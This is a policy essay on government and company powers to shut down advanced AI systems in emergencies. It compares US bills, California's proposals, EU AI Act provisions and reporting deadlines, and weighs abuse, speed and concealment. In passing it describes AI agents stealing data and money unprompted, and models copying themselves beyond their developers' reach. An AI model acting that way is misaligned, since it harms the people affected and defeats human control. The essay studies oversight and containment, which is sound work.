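With a 15-day limit, the report on the accurate alert of 27 June would have been due the day after agents first took data from Hugging Face. With a 48-hour limit, officials would have had 12 days before the data was taken to ask why the tests were still running. They might still have accepted the on-call staff's advice that the run didn't need to stop, but someone outside the company would have had to agree with it.

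### A button for the companies, or for the state

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would make the company, not the government, responsible for deciding when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and one objection is enough to defeat such a request. The Senate has not voted the bill down, but the bill would now have to pass by the ordinary route.

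Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. The cost and revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917 exclude most medical software. But if the Secretary ordered a large developer to stop a model, every prescription program built on it would stop too.

Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on the same subject. In 2024 he had vetoed a state bill that would have required kill switches. The new order did not create a shutdown power either, but it required state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Among the subjects was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with ongoing testing of the switch by independent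 inspectors (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)).

The agencies answered with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which proposes letting state officials order an immediate stop if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. A company could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime.

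Under California's plan, the developer would act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report, companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, including steps to halt training and disable agents. California's plan could therefore apply to a system that no customer has used, whereas H.R. 9917 might not.

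None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority".

In October, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. A judge has less reason than a governor to favour or punish a company, but knows no more about AI and has to hear the evidence first. Waiting for a hearing could work for a planned release but would be too slow for agents that are already moving money. A reasonable compromise would let an official order a stop for a few days and require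 a judge's approval for anything longer.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them in daily use can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. These overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output.

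High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or help to run critical infrastructure, and some AI in products such as medical devices. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if it seems to present a risk. This division of duties makes sense, because a stop button is of little use if the person overseeing the system lacks the training or authority to press it.

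The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules probably would not cover the clinics' ordering agents, because buying gloves is not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Article 14 would not have covered OpenAI's July tests either, since the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

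The European Commission has a separate power, under Article 93, over the large general-purpose models on which such systems run. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. This is closer to a government shutdown order than Article 14 is, but it is better suited to a weeks-long dispute than to an emergency that unfolds in hours.

### Who tells whom

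An official can't order a shutdown before learning of the danger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments and developers agree beforehand on what counts as a loss of control, which signs to watch for and how to escalate. They should also rehearse together. The developer will usually see the danger first, but it may need a cloud provider to cut off servers and a government to warn other countries.

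*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) builds on China's four-phase emergency system of prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities are extending this system to AI, but the practical measures for prevention and warning are still under development. The paper suggests borrowing them from the safety policies of leading AI companies, under which companies test models for dangerous abilities before release and prepare measures for each level of danger. A government could then respond to a test result before anything had gone wrong, but H.R. 9917 would not allow this.

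The deadlines for telling somebody vary enormously.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August procedure | Monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes, then 30 minutes to rule out a real problem |
| China's rules for serious cybersecurity incidents | Network operator tells the authorities | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
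| California's proposal | Developer tells the state | 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| California's current law | Developer tells the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| H.R. 9917 | Developer tells the Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Provider tells the national regulator | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

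California's current law sends urgent reports to law enforcement, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. CalMatters notes that the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Many break-ins by AI agents would not qualify, so a shorter reporting deadline would achieve little without a wider definition of an incident.

The right person to tell also depends on whether somebody caused the incident deliberately. If a criminal has instructed the clinics' agents to steal, blocking his account may end the danger. The police need the evidence, and a public warning could alert him. If the agents steal without being told to, every copy may have the same fault, and other companies using the model need to know at once. The engineer may be unable to tell which it is within her hour, so she should first cut off payments, preserve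 the logs and tell the model's developer, since these steps suit both cases.

The response can then grow with the evidence. A stolen password on one account warrants blocking that account and phoning the clinic. The same behaviour in ten unrelated clinics suggests the model is the cause, and would justify stopping every agent and telling the government that afternoon.

### Can officials be trusted with the power?

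A government that can switch off a company's main product could threaten to do so to punish a critic or win an unrelated concession, without ever issuing an order that a court could review. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

H.R. 9917 offers some protection, since the Secretary must report each order to Congress and a court can review the order. But the report has no deadline, and the company's first appeal goes to the official who issued the order. California's requirement to lift an order once the danger has passed is better, though officials would decide when it has passed. A fixed expiry date would be a stronger protection, because the government would have to produce new evidence to keep the system off.

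An attacker who gained the power to order a shutdown could also cut off hospitals and everyone else who depends on the model. Under H.R. 9917, officials would order the company to act using its own controls and would have no remote control themselves. An attacker could forge an order, but a call to a known number would expose most forgeries within minutes. The company's stop system is a more attractive target. It should only be able to halt agents, so that someone who broke into it could cause an outage but not read medical records or start new agents.

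### Can they act in time?

Officials may not understand an AI system well enough to know when to stop it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the California and federal proposals for assuming that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe and for leaving the triggers undefined. California's answer is to have independent inspectors assess models continuously and give the state their full findings. But inspectors who depend on developers for work may hesitate to offend them. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The state may therefore assign inspectors itself.

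Regulators who know a system better do not always stop it sooner. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it, but grounded it a day later. The FAA knew the aircraft best but was among the last regulators to act, because it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes. Officials can reduce this delay by deciding in advance what evidence is enough to order a shutdown, and by accepting that some shutdowns will turn out to be unnecessary.

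Even with good triggers, a government is too slow to respond first. In the July attack, a report within 48 hours of the agents' return to the internet would have left officials little more than a day before the first theft, and a faster AI system would have left them no time at all. The automatic trip and the engineer have to handle the first hour. The government's power is most useful afterwards, when a company has had time to act and has chosen not to.

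### What about copies nobody controls?

A shutdown order to a developer doesn't stop copies on other people's computers. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, officials may have nobody to send an order to.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity quickly. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even if grid power were then cut, backup generators could keep the AI running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how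 to carry out that decision.

A shutdown power is useful even though it can't reach every copy of a model. The most capable models mostly run in data centres that a few companies control, where they can be stopped before they copy themselves elsewhere. California's requirement for joint plans with cloud providers deals with part of the problem, because the provider knows which machines run the model. Once copies have escaped, officials can only protect the likely targets and search for the computers running them.

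### Would companies stop reporting?

A company has a reason not to report an incident if the report can lead to a compulsory shutdown. An engineer might describe a break-out as a configuration error, or a manager might tell staff not to look too closely. H.R. 9917 strengthens this incentive by sending the incident report to the same official who can order the shutdown. The bill does exempt confidential information in the report from public disclosure, and the Secretary must consider whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation when setting a fine. But the prospect of a lower fine does little to encourage reporting by a company that expects to lose its product.

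One of the bill's supporters sees a commercial incentive in the other direction, arguing in a statement released by Rep. Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers their competitors can't. That may well be true of a hospital choosing a supplier, but customers would reward developers more for being able to stop their agents than for admitting that a stop was necessary.

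American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which studies the reports but cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator can punish pilots, but it usually does not fine them or suspend their licences for unintentional mistakes they report within ten days. AI companies could similarly report near misses to a body that cannot order shutdowns. They would still report incidents that pose an immediate danger directly to officials with the power to order one.

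Whistleblowers make concealment riskier, and California's advisers want to extend legal protection to contractors and former employees. The law could also discourage concealment by letting a developer that reports an incident within 48 hours choose how to contain its system, as long as the containment works, and having officials decide for a developer that hides one.
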